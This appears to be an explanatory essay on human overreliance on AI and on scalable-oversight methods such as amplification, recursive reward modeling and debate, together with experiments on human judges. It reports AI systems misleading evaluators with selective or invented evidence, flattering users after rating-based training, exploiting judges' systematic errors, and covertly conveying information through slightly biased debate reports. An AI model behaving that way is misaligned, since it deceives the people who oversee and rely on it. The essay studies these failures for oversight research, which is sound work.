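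Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had been warned then misjudged 15% of the samples the AI had got wrong, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. This is promising, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

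A warning can also make people distrust news in general. *Echoes of Doubt*, by Tulin and Pantazi, describes an experiment in which people watched videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can be used for political disinformation or art. Afterward, the viewers judged more news to be false but were no better at telling true news from false.

### Tools beside the answer

A warning still leaves people to find the error themselves. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether putting a way to check next to the answer helps. They asked 477 people to try a supposed health assistant that gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before going on,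 and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust in the AI fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did. That rate is fairly high, but the button was prominent and they had just read some very strange medical claims. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment also can't show whether the button would have made people doubt true answers.

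Links to sources are a more common tool, but they may reassure people instead of prompting them to check. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Checking less may be sensible if the source is real and supports the answer, but a reader can't know that without opening it. The study measured intentions, so actual checking could differ.

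In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, chatbot users took the presence of links as a sign of accuracy. They mostly checked an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when a lot was at stake. Checking high-stakes answers is a good habit, but checking only the answers that seem wrong misses the errors people find believable.

Designers could also give chatbots a cooler tone, but this would probably make people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, without helping them much to tell the two apart. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted false information more when the chatbot was more conversational. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave people either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and praised their questions. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly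 as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Answering first

People can check an AI's answer more easily if they already have their own to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. In their experiment, 199 people chose how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation right away.

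Later work suggests that answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They may have been reluctant to give up a finding once they had committed to it. The study was small, but its participants were professionals doing familiar work.

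*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance in trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team had to agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AIs, and could then change it. The teams usually used the suggestions well, though they failed to adopt a correct one somewhat more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. Every team answered first on these questions, so the tournaments can't show how teams would have done without answering first.

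Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer is most useful to people who know something about the subject. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis will notice when the AI's differs and can find out why. The patient asking about Paxlovid would only be guessing, and if the guess matched the AI's wrong answer, that answer might become more convincing.

Slowing people down seems to help less than other approaches. *To Trust or to Think* tested a delay along with other designs. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, which used general judgment problems without AI, found only equivocal evidence that slow thinking had even a small benefit. In the same study, paying people for accuracy improved their performance slightly, while making them hurry worsened it by a larger amount. Removing a deadline may therefore help more than adding a delay.

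### Why explanations often disappoint

Explanations from the AI don't help much on average, although someone who can follow its reasoning might notice where it goes wrong. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

People treat a longer explanation as evidence that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

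People also rely on the wrong features. Gor and colleagues found that how coherent an explanation was and how well it reflected the question's meaning helped predict whether the AI was right, but the players were swayed more by quotations and by wording that resembled the question.

An explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes when checking it is much easier than solving the problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find their way out of mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, an explanation that marked the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Tracing a route to check for walls is far quicker than finding one. The benefit shrank when the explanation was harder to follow.

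The same principle applies to written answers. If a chatbot tells the patient that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together because the body processes them differently, the patient needs to know pharmacology to judge the reason. If it instead points to the drug interaction section of Paxlovid's label, the patient can find verapamil listed there. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question, which players could check against the question itself, made teams 12% more likely to abandon their own wrong answer.

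### Saying how sure the AI is

Expressions of uncertainty can also help by showing people which answers to check. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and were more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Vaguer phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. But Yazan and colleagues note that people with the AI were less accurate overall than people without it.

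Hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy. People then judged more accurately which answers were right, without having to become more vigilant.

It is hard to get a good enough estimate of an AI's accuracy. When players and their AI partners disagreed in the trivia tournaments, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence was little better than choosing at random. One AI identified a figure in a multicolored top hat as Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Those AIs used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may estimate their accuracy better.

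### Does training protect professionals?

Doctors have the knowledge and the duty to check medical advice, so training them to use AI critically might work better than training the public. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) examined this in a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

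Doctors given only sound advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given some faulty advice scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three faulty cases, the second group would have scored about 28 points lower on each of them.

This training did not prevent overreliance in the trial, but it may still have helped. Every doctor had received it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap may partly reflect how much sound advice helped the other doctors, as well as how much faulty advice did harm. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would need to train some doctors and not others, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

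Limited evidence suggests that knowledge of AI can help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and no detectably worse when it was right. But the experiment didn't assign people different levels of familiarity, so this is only a correlation, and the phishing trials at UC San Diego Health show that workplace training can do much less than a correlation suggests.

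### Why products may not adopt what works

In *To Trust or to Think*, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Those designs made them wait or do work they had hoped the AI would do. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, although people who don't may need the most help.

A company that sells a chatbot therefore has little commercial reason to adopt such designs. Users notice every delay but may never notice the errors it prevents, so a competitor that answers at once will look better to most of them. A warm, conversational style also increases trust. In Pyae's survey, people who often asked a chatbot to improve its answers were much more satisfied with it than those who rarely did, but double-checking was only weakly linked to satisfaction. Developers who want satisfied customers will find it easier to justify a better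 "rewrite" button than better fact-checking tools.

Some remedies avoid this conflict. Pointing to the exact passage of a drug label makes checking quicker, and wording that reflects the model's confidence saves people from checking answers that don't need it. Employers also differ from chatbot companies because they may bear the consequences of errors their staff accept. A hospital can require doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, even if they dislike doing so. But the radiologists' results suggest that the hospital should first test whether this makes doctors reject good advice.

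### Making the check routine

Most of these remedies try to make people suspicious at the right moment. A routine check, such as always calling a pharmacist before combining medicines, doesn't depend on suspicion. A lawyer who looks up every citation before filing will catch an invented one even if it looks convincing. Pyae proposes treating everyday checking as a habit that people can keep even with a chatbot they trust.

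A routine works only if it includes a real check. A lawyer who looks up a citation gets a clear result even when bored. People who approve an AI agent's commands also follow a routine, but clicking "approve" checks nothing unless they have read the command. In Anthropic's experiment, most participants approved a dangerous command.

Software can carry out many checks of the first kind without anyone having to remember them, such as confirming that a cited case exists, comparing a prescription with a list of known interactions, or running tests on new code. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing some of the checking even earlier, by having qualified experts test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes and then certify them, instead of explaining each decision to users afterward. That would reduce the number of wrong answers users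 receive, but they couldn't tell from a system's certificate which answers were still wrong.

An automatic check can also do harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose a reader catches 40 of every 100 errors, and an automatic check catches 30% of errors whether or not the reader would have noticed them. If the reader keeps looking just as hard, 42 errors get through. If the reader sees a green checkmark and stops looking, 70 get through, compared with 60 if there were no automatic check.

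AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomized experiment in which people judged political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled true headlines as false, people believed them less, and when it was unsure about false headlines, people believed them more. Today's models are much better fact-checkers, but they still make mistakes.

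Somebody therefore has to test the checker, though not every user needs to. A few specialists can give it answers they already know to be right or wrong and count how many it misjudges. A hospital could regularly test its prescription software with dangerous drug combinations, including newly discovered ones, and with safe ones that should pass. The specialists can spend hours on a case that a user would have to judge in seconds, and they can repeat the test whenever the software changes.

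Pharmacologists have independently established many of the answers about drug interactions, so a checker can be tested against them. Testing a checker that judges plans for AI research or predictions about the next decade is much harder, because specialists may not know which answers are right.

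## What do scalable-oversight arguments assume about the human judge?

AI developers want models to do work that even specialists struggle to check, such as planning research or writing very long proofs. A model trained on human ratings picks up the judges' mistakes. Scalable oversight methods therefore try to break a question that is too hard for a person into steps that a person can judge. Three proposals from 2018 do this in different ways.

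### Dividing up the work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which gives a person several copies of an AI as assistants. Suppose a city must choose between two transit designs whose results would take about ten years to see. The person asks one copy to compare the costs, another to work out whom each design would serve badly, and a third to look for risks, then weighs their answers. The developer trains the AI to give the person's final answer directly. Copies of the improved AI become better assistants for the next round, and the process repeats.

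The method works only if a person helped by several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, because each round builds on the one before. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and the AI learned them almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real problems well.

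*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a common way of training AI, in which a "reward model" learns to predict how a person would rate an output and its scores guide the training of another AI. This doesn't work if the person can't rate the output. To rate a fantasy novel, for example, someone would have to read all of it. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person rates the novel with their help. The developer trains the assistants on human ratings too, which is easier because each assistant has a narrower job.

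Leike and colleagues assume that work is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. They note that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, and suggest also asking for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to write. The experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, gives some reason to doubt that this helps.

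The person must also make sure the evaluation covers everything important. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, the AI may learn to copy. An assistant's mistakes can also affect the AI it helps to train, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors would grow or shrink from one stage to the next. With each stage, the person leaves more of the evaluation to assistants they have come to trust, so the method depends on people knowing how far to trust an AI. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned this only when they had feedback.

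### How debate narrows an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs argue in front of a person, who picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

One example in scalable-oversight arguments is counting prime numbers, which are numbers above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. In a small version, an AI called Alice says there are 26 primes from 1 to 100. There are really 25, but the judge doesn't want to test every number. The rules require Alice to split the range in two and give a count for each part. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and an opposing AI called Bob says which.

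| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower part | Alice's count for the upper part | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 (1–50) | 11 (51–100) | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 (51–75) | 5 (76–100) | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 (76–88) | 3 (89–100) | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 (89–94) | 1 (95–100) | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 (89–91) | 0 (92–94) | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 (89–90) | 1 (91) | 91 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 91 is prime. Even a dispute about the first billion numbers would narrow to a single number after about 30 splits. Bob points out that 7 times 13 is 91, and wins. But 91 looks prime to many people, and a judge who ignored Bob's multiplication would give Alice the win.

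Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs debating a proof that is thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One AI names the first line it considers wrong, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge may not know what the words in it mean but can still check its logic. For example, if A is the only partner of B, and there is only one B, then there is only one A. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people can judge such debates well enough.

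The mathematical results are more encouraging. Irving and colleagues showed that if both AIs argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take an astronomically long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read, assuming the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. One AI writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. If the computation consists of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to locate the disputed step and three to check it.

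### What the judge has to get right

A human judge can be much less capable than the AIs, but each oversight method still needs the judge to be competent, attentive, hard to sway by presentation, and free of errors that an AI can exploit.

| What the person needs | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ask useful smaller questions and combine the answers | Divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out | Judge the last disputed step correctly |
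| Attention | Notice when an assistant's answer makes no sense | Notice when an assistant's report is wrong | Follow the dispute to its end |
| No systematic errors | The AI would learn to repeat them | The AI would learn to exploit them | The debaters would learn to steer toward them |
| Resistance to framing | Ignore how assistants word their answers | Ignore what assistants choose to emphasize | Ignore which true points the debaters choose to raise |

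Irving and colleagues raised several of these problems themselves. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so if one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. A judge might also be able to follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. Possible remedies include having several judges vote, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question people can't judge reliably.

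They would also have judges reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled. A debate that ends in "we can't tell" is harmless, but a successful lie by an AI could be disastrous. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI offered them an answer, so judges might need explicit instructions to accept "we can't tell" as a result.

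### When the opponent can't find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because it could tell which part of each range Alice had miscounted. An AI may instead produce a long argument whose flaw its opponent can't find, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a way to avoid it for some kinds of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees for the same kinds.

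In one example, Alice claims that most of the published research on a question supports a certain assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If most of the papers don't support it, then at most 49 do, so Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie.

If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one misdescribed paper could make the claim false, but Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking it. Li and colleagues' rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence. This seems a fair rule for human judges, who should be suspicious of a conclusion that would fail if any one of 50 uncertain judgments were wrong.

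The method can still require many judgments, because a dispute about one paper may need breaking down twice more. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false statement at each of three levels, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of exposing the lie. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 190 debates, each ending in a judgment. That is far fewer than the nearly one million statements to check if every claim rested on 99 others, but far more than the single judgment needed when the opponent knows where the flaw is. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assuming more about how human judgment works.

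### Lapses that recur

Scalable-oversight arguments mostly treat whatever the human judge says as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for a person who makes mistakes while questioning a single AI. In its example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions, and compares the AI's answer with the records.

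A conflict can get past this check in two ways. The organizer may pick a requirement that the schedule happens to meet, or may pick the right one and misread the times. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

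1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose a false claim passes a properly conducted check 10% of the time, and the person lapses 20% of the time. The formula gives a 28% chance that the false claim gets through. Adding the two risks gives 30% because it counts the cases where both occur twice. If every round carries the same 28% risk, regardless of earlier results, a false claim gets through all five rounds about 0.2% of the time.

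But suppose one person in five misreads this kind of record every time, and the other four never do. The average lapse rate is still 20%, yet extra rounds hardly help, because the people who missed the error in the first round will miss it in the fifth. The table assumes that a lapse always lets the false claim through.

| Rounds of checking | False claims accepted if lapses are independent | False claims accepted if the same people always lapse |
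|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' proof requires c to hold after every possible course of the conversation, including one in which the person has already made a mistake, though it doesn't require the rounds to be independent. If someone who has lapsed once is certain to lapse again, c can't be set at 80%, even if people perform 80% of checks correctly on average. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence for the figure their proof needs. This matters in practice because the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement both suggest that people become more likely to miss an error after a long run of checks that found nothing.

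Extra rounds also increase underreliance. If the AI always answers adequately and the person does 80% of checks correctly, the proof guarantees only a 33% chance that a true claim passes five rounds, because any mistake might lead to a rejection. Smaller checks can help if people make fewer mistakes on them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' calculations, five small checks let a false claim through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for one large check that would be perfect if people made no mistakes. But the human error rates in that calculation were assumed, and the research had no human participants.

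Random checks can also be inefficient. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organizer who performs 90% of checks correctly. They calculate that the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, which is as much effort as going through the whole list three times. A second AI that pointed straight to the conflict would save nearly all of that work, which is a large part of debate's appeal.

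### Errors that an AI can exploit

Asking more people or asking again usually corrects random mistakes, but it doesn't work if most people get the same kind of question wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests a way to make debate more robust to such errors. Suppose judges are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The rules could let the AI attacking a claim overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. The claim would then survive only if its support didn't depend on any such small set of answers.

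Debaters help to choose the questions the judge faces. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but if a debater learns to steer half of its disputes into that 1%, the judge will be wrong about half of the disputes. The error rate on such questions is also hard to measure, because many of them have no independent source of right answers. One commenter on the post suggests raising the assumed error rate until the method stops producing useful work, then lowering it a little, but concedes that this "isn't amazing".

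In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won 89% of the time. The remaining errors were much less evenly spread, and it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could show only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have a line. Debate removed most of the errors, but a liar could cause many of the rest by exploiting the judge's particular weakness.

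*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if training discourages the mistakes reviewers catch in AI-generated safety research, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Several AIs may also make the same mistake because they share training data and methods.

Hired judges may share a bias toward the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since somebody is paying them to evaluate it. A judge who starts with this belief may read every ambiguous answer in the model's favor, and more rounds of questioning would not correct that.

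### Misleading with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still come away with a mistaken idea. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of an AI that correctly argues a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The AI wins the debate honestly, and the judge may blame the maintenance crew even though nobody has debated the cause.

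The mathematical result concerns a narrower case, in which an AI has to report a long series of probabilities and its opponent can successfully challenge a report only if it is off by more than a set amount. The AI can shade every report slightly in one direction without much reducing its chance of winning. Over many rounds, the pattern can convey a lot of information about a question outside the debate, even though a single shaded report reveals almost nothing.

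Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over many rounds. Under their rule, averaging over 100 rounds can catch a consistent bias one-tenth the size of the smallest that a single-round challenge would catch. This takes the judge more work and catches only that kind of consistent bias. It wouldn't reveal a one-sided choice of evidence about a bridge.

They did not test how much a framing like the one about the bridge would influence people. The framing might matter little if the judge only had to decide whether to close the bridge. The risk is greater if the same judge then decides who was at fault, because the first debate may have left them with a belief that the second debate has to overcome.

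### Do these plans depend on vigilant people?

Most of the evidence that people rarely check AI answers concerns ordinary users rather than hired judges, so it does not by itself rule out plans in which people supervise advanced AI. A developer can choose judges who are good at the work, give them short shifts, and dismiss those who click through without reading.

Debate also makes careless acceptance harder. A chatbot user can accept every answer, but a debate judge has to choose between two contradictory answers. At least one must be wrong, so the judge sees wrong answers often and the prevalence effect should be weaker. This advantage may fade if training succeeds and both AIs nearly always tell the truth. Irving and colleagues worry that the debaters might then forget how to expose lies, and the judges could get out of practice too.

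Developers can test judges by planting errors among the arguments they evaluate. If a judge catches 59 planted errors in a row, the developer can be about 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. The same confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1% requires about 300 catches in a row. Planted errors may also keep judges alert, as in Becker and colleagues' visual searches, but probably only for errors that resemble the planted ones. This seriously limits the method, because developers can plant only errors they understand, and a debater may have learned to exploit a weakness nobody has thought to test.

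The developer may also need relatively few human judgments. A developer that needs a thousand judgments can pay an expert to spend a day on each, but one that needs ten million can't. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program standing in for the person had to break down a problem only about 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Real tasks would need more of these breakdowns than the experiments did.

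Both the amplification and debate proposals limit the number of human judgments partly by training a model to imitate the judge, so that the model can settle most cases without a person. The model isn't subject to fatigue, but it may learn the judge's systematic errors and apply them to every case. Using few human judgments therefore makes each one easier to get right, but makes a shared misconception more damaging.

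So the plans need much less everyday vigilance than the objection implies. They depend more on whether people can judge the final step and whether AIs can learn to exploit the mistakes that careful people make. Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is encouraging, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simpler methods they tested.

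### When users do the judging

The objection is much stronger when the judges are ordinary users, such as people rating a chatbot's answers. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that an AI trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might learn to "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

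Users usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil might give a thumbs-up to a clear, reassuring answer, take both medicines, and never think to change the rating. Nobody tests these judges with planted errors, and a careless rating has almost no consequences for them, although it may affect how the model answers millions of other people. OpenAI said the users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, while some of the expert testers hired to judge the model had felt its behavior was slightly off, which the users' ratings had not shown.

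People who approve an AI agent's actions are also judges. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. Users often make these decisions in the middle of other work, without the training or light workload that a developer could give a hired judge.

The law sometimes relies on human judgment too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for systems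 like these and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

These overseers will mostly be professionals such as recruiters and loan officers. The Act requires their employers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which ordinary users often lack. But warnings and training have had mixed results, so knowing about automation bias probably gives limited protection.

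Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes, but both may wrongly confirm the match if the system has picked out someone who looks very like the suspect.

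Employers could test their overseers the way developers test hired judges. A bank could mix into its loan officers' normal work applications with known errors in the AI's assessment, and count how many the officers catch. Article 14 doesn't require this, so a bank could comply without finding out whether its loan officers notice the AI's errors.

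## How well do human judges do when oversight methods are tested?

In several experiments, human judges did better when they heard two sides than when they heard one. But the judges usually worked for short periods, cared about getting the answers right, and received advice that was wrong half the time. They did much worse when they expected the AI to be right, or when it had been trained to win their approval.

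### Judges who can't see the evidence

To test debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. Software confirmed that each quotation was genuine.

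Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, with the debaters standing in for future AI systems. They included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Their hourly wage didn't depend on their accuracy, but a leaderboard ranked judges by a score that penalized misplaced confidence. A judge who gave an answer a 90% chance of being right lost 0.15 points if it was right and 3.3 if it was wrong. Judges also lost 0.05 points for each extra round. They learned the correct answer after every debate.

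The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began months after the debates and the mix of participants had changed.

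Even these judges were sometimes careless. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In a third of them, they stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to respond. When judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. With consultancy, they were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

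Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, selected for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Each judged 47 questions over four weeks, with no feedback after the initial training.

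With only the question and the two answers, human judges were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges also had a fairly good idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

These are the best results for debate with human judges, but they depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without those quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. The judges were mainly limited by not being able to read the text, and debate gave them the relevant parts. Debate may help less when a judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

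### Training an AI to win approval

Many oversight plans aim to train an AI on human judges' verdicts, but neither experiment did this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects the people who later evaluate the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

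In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests.

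Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. On questions about passages, evaluators accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after it was trained on a reward that imitated evaluators' ratings. A reward based on votes from a public chatbot comparison site had a similar effect. On programming tasks, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 18 points. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

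The trained model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed on difficult cases. Evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program could pass them without solving the whole problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the models on substitutes for live human verdicts. For passages, they used software that predicted human ratings, as developers normally do. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because this roughly matched what evaluators checked. The models were also small. Evaluators had three minutes, which isn't long enough to read a passage of several thousand words, so the experiment is good evidence about hurried judges, but developers could reduce the problem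 by allowing more time.

### When judges know the AI is usually right

Judges have good reason to be suspicious of a consultant who lies half the time, but people who evaluate a successful AI will usually expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested judges with this expectation. They told the judges that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

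In the first experiment, 192 people each answered one question on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose between two possible answers, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model, and answered again, which took about seven minutes in total. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both answers.

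The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by copying its answers. They began with almost no preference for the AI's answer, giving it about a 53% chance of being right, and ended at about 81%. They moved less toward its answer when it was wrong, but the difference was too small for them to match its accuracy.

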